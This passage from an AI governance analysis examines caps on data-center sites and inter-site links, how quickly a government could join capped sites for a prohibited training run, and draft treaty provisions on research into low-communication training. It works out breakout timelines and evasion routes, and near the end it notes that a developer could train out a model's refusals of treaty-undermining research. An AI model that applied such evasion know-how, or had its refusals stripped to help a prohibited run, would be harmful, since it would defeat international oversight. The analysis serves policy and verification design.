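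A link cap would do little to disrupt the delivery of training text, which needs only about 112 megabits a second for each of the ten sites. Saving copies of the model is a bigger problem. If a half-trained model and its working data came to 10 terabytes, saving them through a 3-gigabit connection would take more than seven hours. The developer would need storage inside the hall, and inspectors would have to make sure that the storage had no other connection.

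### Exempting storage networks

A cap could also apply only to the network that joins accelerators to one another and exempt the one that joins them to storage. Cisco, which makes equipment for both, calls the first the back end and the second the front end. The back end carries the constant exchanges between chips. The front end carries users' requests and loads data from storage, and it can tolerate more delay and lost data.

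Exempting the front-end network from the cap would protect replication and loading, but that network reaches the same chips as the back-end network. Cisco is testing ways to extend either network over hundreds of kilometers. A developer could therefore send updates from low-communication training over the front end. The exemption would be safe only for storage that accelerators couldn't reach, which would exclude the storage holding their models and training data.

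### Licensed bursts

A regulator could keep the everyday cap low and license short periods of faster transfer. A company could then load a dataset or restore a failed site without a permanent fast link. At 30 terabits a second, the 100-petabyte restoration would take about seven hours. If the company used that period for synchronous training instead, it would gain only about seven hours of joint training.

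Frequent short bursts are more dangerous than one long one, because the example's sites need only about a second at that rate to exchange a full set of uncompressed updates. With one burst a day, the sites would train separately for about 95,000 steps between exchanges, while the original DiLoCo experiments, on small models, tested at most 2,000. Hourly bursts would reduce the interval to about 4,000 steps, only twice the DiLoCo maximum, and better training methods might eventually tolerate that.

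Emergencies are the main weakness of requiring approval for bursts above the cap. A company can't wait days for permission to restore a hospital's records, so the regulator would have to approve requests almost immediately and check them afterward. A developer could invent an emergency, although repeated failures at the same sites would look suspicious. Bursts also wouldn't help with users' requests or with databases that need continuous copying.

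### Volume quotas

A daily quota would limit how much data a site transfers but not how fast. Under a quota of 10 terabytes a day, a site could receive a 2-terabyte model at full speed and still send users about a day's worth of bare text. The compressed training updates in the example need about 35 terabytes a day, which would exceed the quota.

Ordinary replication would exceed the quota too, because an average Google cluster sends about 25,000 terabytes a day. A quota large enough to allow that traffic would also permit low-communication training with uncompressed updates, which needs about 3,500 terabytes a day.

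If a site could carry over its unused daily allowance of 10 terabytes for a year, it would accumulate about 3,650 terabytes. That is enough for more than 100 days of joint training with compressed updates, and the example's run would take 29 to 50 days. A quota that expired every night would prevent this accumulation, but a company restoring a failed site would then need an emergency license.

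## How quickly separately capped sites could be joined

Even a well-enforced link cap could fail if a government stopped caring about being caught. It could keep every site within its cap for years, then join them and try to finish a prohibited training run before other governments could respond. Such an attempt is called *breakout*, and the time it takes has three parts:

breakout time = time to activate links + time to adapt software + time to train

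The middle term covers only the software work that remains once the links are open, because engineers can do the rest before then. Other governments can stop the run only if they notice the breakout, agree on a response and carry it out in less than the breakout time.

This assumes that the agreement prohibits joint training or caps links. Under a site cap alone, joining the sites would be legal.

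### Laying new fiber

New long-haul fiber routes take years. Zayo had announced a route between Reno, Nevada, and Umatilla, Oregon, by February 2018 (Lightwave, *Zayo's new long-haul dark fiber network to link Reno and Umatilla*, 2018). The California Public Utilities Commission received an application for the California section in October 2020 and approved it in August 2023. Crews then took 22 months to build that 194-mile (312 km) section, with reroutes around wetlands, trees, rocks and archaeological remains. Zayo announced the completion of the full 622-mile (1,000 km) route in November 2025, almost eight years after the first announcement.

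The data center company DC BLOX took less time to build a route of about 475 miles (760 km) between Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, and Atlanta. Crews were already at work in May 2022, when Converge Digest (2022) reported that the company planned to finish in 2023. DC BLOX (2024) announced completion in May 2024.

Permits cause much of the delay. DC BLOX's chief technology officer, Jeff Wabik, says in Data Center Frontier's *AI Puts Fiber on the Critical Path* that a permit for a single segment can take 12 to 18 months. At normal prices, the large cables his customers want take 70 to 80 weeks to arrive, though some are in stock for up to $14 a foot, about twice the usual price. Even at $14 a foot, the cable for ten 500 km links would cost about $230 million, roughly 1% of the cost of the example's chips.

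A government attempting breakout could waive the permits, buy cable already in stock and put crews to work along the whole route at once. Commercial projects don't show how fast that would be, but 5,000 km of trenches would be hard to hide.

It could also lay the fiber years earlier, for ordinary business, without violating a cap on data rates. Companies are already laying long-distance fiber on a large scale. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* describes an 8,000-mile program that includes new routes from Omaha to Chicago and from Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia. Wabik says the smallest cable DC BLOX now commonly installs has 864 fibers, or 432 pairs. A site in the example could synchronize a dense model with just one pair to each neighbor. By the time governments agreed on a cap, many large sites would probably have unused fiber between them.

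### Equipping dark fiber

Using existing conduit or dark fiber can cut deployment from years to months, Carrel writes in *Dark Fiber's 3 Barriers of Land Use, Engineering, and Sales*. ESnet6, which connects the US Department of Energy's laboratories, is a large-scale example. In August 2020, ESnet was installing equipment at more than 300 locations to light about 15,000 miles (24,000 km) of dark fiber (ESnet 2020). The project's director described the optical layer as almost done, according to Converge Digest's *ESnet6 makes progress toward 400G*. Telecom Ramblings' *ESnet Taps Infinera for 600G/800G* reports that the deployment took place within the year, despite the pandemic. That deployment time excludes choosing and ordering equipment, and ESnet didn't expect to finish the whole network until 2023.

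The example's ring of ten links is 5,000 km long, about a fifth the length of ESnet's network. Zayo's route to Reno has 13 amplifier sites over 1,000 km. At that spacing the ring would have about 65 amplifier sites, so crews would have to work at about 75 places, including the ten campuses.

Three months is a reasonable guess for a government that already has the equipment. One that had to order it could wait much longer, since some suppliers are quoting delivery dates in 2028. But a government could stockpile the 400 or so transceivers the ten sites need, or take them from other links.

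### Reopening a throttled link

Reopening a link could take minutes if the fast equipment is still in place, as it would be with the physical switch proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A limit set in software would be just as easy to lift. Lightwave's *DoE’s Energy Science Network launches 46.1-Tbps ESnet6* reports that staff at the network's launch demonstrated setting up connections on demand with a few commands. If technicians had swapped fast transceivers for slow ones and kept the fast ones nearby, they could probably reverse the change in a day or so.

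Scher and Thiergart consider this flexibility both a strength and a weakness. If large training runs became safe, governments could allow them again by changing the network equipment. A country leaving the agreement lawfully could do the same, but so could a government that decided to violate it, perhaps after a change in domestic politics. Scher and Thiergart give the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of such a reversal, and conclude that limits meant to last for decades would need to be more permanent. Limits built into chips are harder to remove, but over decades a determined country could also make its own chips without them.

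### The ten sites under three starting conditions

The table covers the example's run at full efficiency. Its figures are based on assumed times of 22 months for new fiber (as in California), three months to equip dark fiber, and a day to reopen throttled links.

It also allows two weeks for final software work, which is a guess. A government could prepare much of the software at one site by adding artificial delay between groups of chips, as Meta did with spools of fiber. WhiteFiber planned to start selling its service within three months of announcing its test results, according to Converge Digest (2026). A government that had prepared nothing might need longer than that.

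| Starting condition | Activating links | Remaining software work | Training | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unused fiber | 670 days | 14 days | 29 days | 713 days |
| Dark fiber, equipment in stock | 90 days | 14 days | 29 days | 133 days |
| Throttled links | 1 day | 14 days | 29 days | 44 days |
| One site, no links | None | None | 290 days | 290 days |

If the government has to lay new fiber, one site can finish the run alone long before the links are ready. Joining the sites saves time only if the links and software are ready within about 261 days. Activating the links takes about two-thirds of the breakout time with dark fiber, while training takes about two-thirds of it with throttled links.

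The government could start training at one site while it waits. In the dark fiber case, that site could complete 36% of the run in the first 104 days, then send copies of the partly trained model to the others. The ten sites together would finish on about day 123 instead of day 133.

Link activation matters less for larger runs. A run ten times the size would take one site 2,900 days, or nearly eight years, and ten joined sites about 290 days. The breakout time would be about 305 days with throttled links and 394 with dark fiber. Even new fiber would be worth laying, because the total would be 974 days, about a third of the time one site would need.

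The long delays for new and dark fiber apply only if the sites need new links. Low-communication training with 4-bit updates needs less bandwidth than a site may already use to serve customers. If these methods work as well on a trillion-parameter model as they have on small ones, the ten sites could start training over their existing connections and finish in about 43 to 64 days, including the two weeks of software work. To prevent that, an agreement would have to slow every connection to the sites, including the ones that serve customers, and the government could quickly restore their full speed.

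### How quickly others could respond

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how quickly governments could act. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

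On paper, inspectors could arrive six days after a complaint. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and could order an inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would also run its own intelligence efforts, which the other couldn't veto.

If a meter detected the reopened links on the first day and the inspection went ahead on schedule, other governments would have 38 days to stop the run. Economic sanctions are unlikely to work that quickly. The draft also allows countries to sabotage the development through cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force.

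A rival with its own throttled sites might respond by joining them. If it had the same capacity and reacted after six days, it would finish only six days behind the violator. Such a small lead might discourage a government from breaking out, but if it did so anyway, the rival's response would start a race between them.

An agreement could require companies to remove fast equipment instead of throttling it. That would add about three months to a synchronous breakout, and inspectors might notice crews at some of the 75 places that needed work. It would also slow lawful changes, including the emergency transfers a company needs after losing a site.

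### Article V and the case for concentrating chips

Article V of the draft treaty is meant to make chips easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. Countries would have 120 days to find all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them into declared facilities. They would not be allowed to split up clusters to avoid the rule or spread chips over so many locations that monitoring became infeasible. The treaty's technical body could order them to consolidate further.

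Within the same 120 days, each country would have to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

These deadlines work better for tracking chips than for tracking links. A government could submit an accurate register, reopen its throttled links the next day and finish the run 44 days later, before the next update was due. The 14-day notice wouldn't help, because no chips would have moved. To detect this, the treaty would depend on the continuous on-site monitoring it separately requires, which can include measuring network traffic.

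Scher and colleagues favor consolidation partly because of breakout, which a government has less reason to attempt if it expects others to disable its chips. They accept that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would slow breakout more, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. The draft would instead let the council limit chip production so that countries couldn't build up large reserves.

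A site cap disperses chips, which delays a training run but also gives other governments more sites to disable. If all million H100-equivalents were on one campus, a government could start the example's run immediately and finish in 29 days. Splitting them among ten capped sites adds about 15 days if the links are throttled and 104 if the fiber is dark. But other governments would then have to disable nine of the ten sites to keep the run from finishing within six months. If they disabled only eight at the start of training, the remaining two could still finish in about 145 days.

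A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site conflicts only mildly with Article V. The draft lets large data centers stay where they are and in private hands if they accept monitoring, so ten declared sites with a combined million H100-equivalents would satisfy it. A much lower cap would be harder to reconcile with consolidation. At 1,000 per site, the same total would be spread across a thousand sites, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could reliably find undeclared sites of that size.

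The time needed to join sites matters only if the prohibited run is too large for one site to finish quickly. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which a single site at the example's cap could reach in about seven hours. Limits on links between sites would not prevent that, and inspectors would have little time to respond unless they were already there. Chips that the council could shut down remotely would help however many sites were involved, but Scher and colleagues expect that making such controls secure enough will take another two to five years.

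## Whether site caps would speed up research on low-communication training

Better low-communication training would make breakout faster, and caps might encourage developers to work on it. A developer with all its chips on one campus has little use for a training method that tolerates slow links. Such a method would become more valuable if a law split those chips among ten sites, and even more so with a link cap.

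### What a better method would be worth

Under a site cap alone, the developer in the example can lease fiber, synchronize at every step and keep about 95% of its capacity. A perfect low-communication method would recover at most the remaining 50,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $1 billion at $20,000 each, and save part of the fiber cost. Most developers would probably rather buy faster links than risk a new training method.

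With a link cap of 25 gigabits a second, the ten sites would keep 18–32% of their capacity using 4-bit updates, or 58–100% using 100-fold compression if it worked at this scale. The stronger compression would therefore be worth 400,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents, or $8 billion to $14 billion of chips, and the developer couldn't legally get the same gain by adding fiber. So the worry that caps would speed up this research is fairly weak for a site cap alone and much stronger for a link cap.

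### Who already pays for this research

Developers already fund this research, even without site caps. Power shortages are one reason to split a training run across sites, but a company with fast fiber between its sites can do that with existing training methods. Hardware failures are a more direct reason for the research. Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind and Meta have done significant research on decentralized training, partly because the techniques help with these failures and let companies reuse older hardware.

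In Google's failure simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight separate learners outperformed the better synchronous version by the work of about 360,000 chips. That is close to what a better method might gain under the link cap, and a developer could get it on a single campus. With 150,000 chips, the advantage was only about 15,000 chips' worth.

Another motive for this research is to use idle chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025, with less than 2% in any one data center, and thought a significant fraction might be idle for long periods. Startups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis want to train models over the internet on chips like these. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) has the more political aim of letting networks of small contributors train capable models without depending on centralized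 infrastructure.

Epoch AI looked at more than 100 papers for its review, so the field is already active. A link cap might still change who works on which problem. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. Extreme compression now matters mostly to small companies with slow connections, but the richest developers would also need it under a strict link cap.

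### Growth in scale and growth in efficiency

Epoch AI also found that the computation used in decentralized training runs over the internet grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and December 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year but were still about 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade.

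Epoch AI's main doubt is whether these projects can gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Templar, had about the effective speed of 2,300 H100s at 40% utilization. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was nearly three times as fast at its peak. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the current growth rate for another three to six years. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability within a decade to detect frontier runs by physical means.

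The 2026 evidence doesn't yet show the same growth. Covenant-72B, which Rahman listed in May as the largest published run based on DiLoCo, was slightly smaller than the largest runs in Epoch AI's review, which used about 6 × 10²³ operations. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by May. Five months is too short to establish a slowdown, since one large run could restore the trend.

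For a site cap, how little data a run has to exchange matters more than how many chips volunteers can gather, because the developer in the example already owns a million H100-equivalents. The table compares the data each participant sent with what it would have sent if it had shared a 16-bit gradient at every step.

| Run | Year | Total operations | Reduction in outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10²² | About 200-fold |
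| Google's billion-parameter test | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | About 400-fold |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 2,200-fold |

The reduction in communication grew about 11-fold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, in less than two years. Rahman's simulator assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold, and he raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant-72B. If the reduction kept growing at that rate, a regulator that set a link cap at a tenth of what current methods need would have to lower it again within about two years. But three runs are too few to establish a trend, and Covenant-72B's method reduces incoming data much less than outgoing data.

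Developers could also go further with methods they already have. Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression and better overlap would let a network like INTELLECT-1's train a model with about 256 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used. That would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1/65 of the example's run. Researchers have not yet tested all these methods together at that scale.

Progress in how much a model learns from each operation is harder to judge. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation from Google's experiments suggests that training with 10,000 copies of a model would take about six times as much computation as training on a single cluster. Nobody appears to have tracked whether this penalty is shrinking from year to year.

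### Evidence from export controls

The closest historical parallel is the US export controls on AI chips, which began restricting the most advanced chips in October 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with the rules. The H800's slower connections resemble a link cap in some ways, but they affected communication inside a cluster, not between distant sites.

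*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) presents case studies, mainly of Tencent, in which Chinese developers used better training software to get strong results from chips they could legally buy. It also finds that major Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips. Case studies like these can't show how much of the software work the companies would have done without the controls.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader pattern by counting contributions by authors in China and the United States to papers on six kinds of efficiency, including model compression and cheaper training. After the 2022 controls, China's count rose relative to America's. But these are raw counts, and China's output of AI papers was rising quickly anyway. ChatGPT also came out within two months of the controls and changed what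 researchers everywhere worked on. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association. We can learn very little from it about low-communication training, because "communication-efficient training" is one of 16 search terms in one of the six categories.

Their study of software use has a better comparison group, developers in the United States. Around four US policy announcements, developers in China increased their copying of language-model repositories more than US developers did. But the study infers a developer's country from the time of day, and copying software is not the same as inventing a training method.

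Other causes could explain the focus on efficiency. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes it to export controls together with weaker domestic chips and less capital. Restrictions can also push effort away from efficiency. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how the controls encouraged China to make more of its own chips and chipmaking equipment. A developer under a site cap might likewise put its effort into fiber. Restrictions plausibly encourage research on efficiency, but the causal evidence is weak because none of these studies isolates the effect on low-communication training.

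Restrictions on computing power could even slow such research, because researchers need chips for their experiments, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. But a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site is much too high to do that, since a site at the cap could repeat Google's trillion-token test of a 5-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes.

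### Restricting the research itself

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict the research directly. Article VIII names "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would let someone develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) outside monitored facilities. It also covers methods designed to evade the agreement's limits on total computation.

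A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as prohibited or controlled. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and governments would have to monitor controlled research. Article IX would require each country to penalize violations. The United States and China could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to keep track of many of the top researchers, because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

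Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because, as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

Article VIII suits their treaty better than it would suit a site cap. Inspectors could monitor all ten known sites in the example, so a method for linking them might not count as enabling development outside monitored facilities. But the method might also work for hidden clusters, and officials would have to decide which use mattered more.

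Restrictions on publication have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it, and the United States controlled cryptography as a military export until 1996. American courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule violates freedom of speech. A publication ban would come too late for the methods in the table, which are already public. It could also make a link cap harder to set, because regulators rely on published experiments to estimate how much bandwidth training needs. They would have to get this information through confidential reports instead.

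Small experiments would be hard to police. The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10²² operations. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to escape registration, could repeat one of Google's 2.4-billion-parameter DiLoCo runs in about 30 hours. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow improvement in training software from threefold a year to 50% a year.

Slower progress would also weaken a site cap by making longer training runs worthwhile. A run is too long if a later, better-equipped one would overtake it. By a formula that Rahman uses, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current rates of progress, but about two years under the treaty. A developer with one capped site might then be willing to spend 290 days on the example's run, and would not need to link several sites.

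The research also has peaceful uses. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralized training could limit the power of a few companies and preserve privacy, which would give developers access to more data. Article VIII permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but that exception might not cover a general training method. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, though they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

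### AI systems as researchers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that AI systems might automate algorithm research relatively early. This research is mostly intellectual and engineering work, and developers can use the results in their next training run. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but no laboratory appears to have published AI's share of research on training methods.

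Research on low-communication training looks well suited to automation. Each experiment produces a clear score, the model's loss at a given data rate, and small experiments finish within hours. Large tests would remain slower because they need many chips, no matter how many AI researchers a company has. But a developer under the example's cap has plenty of chips. One site would need 29 days to complete a test that uses a tenth of the full run's computation.

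Neither type of cap would prevent AI systems from doing this research, because they do it by running inference, which a site cap doesn't restrict and a link cap is designed to allow. Article IX's interviews and employment checks would also reveal less if AI systems did most of the research. Scher and colleagues recognize that once AI can do much of AI development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

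Scher and Thiergart proposed a rule that AI systems refuse research that would undermine an agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of work. But a developer that controlled its own model could try to train the refusals out of it.

AI could also help regulators, for example by finding new training methods before developers use them, but only if regulators could quickly lower a link cap in response.
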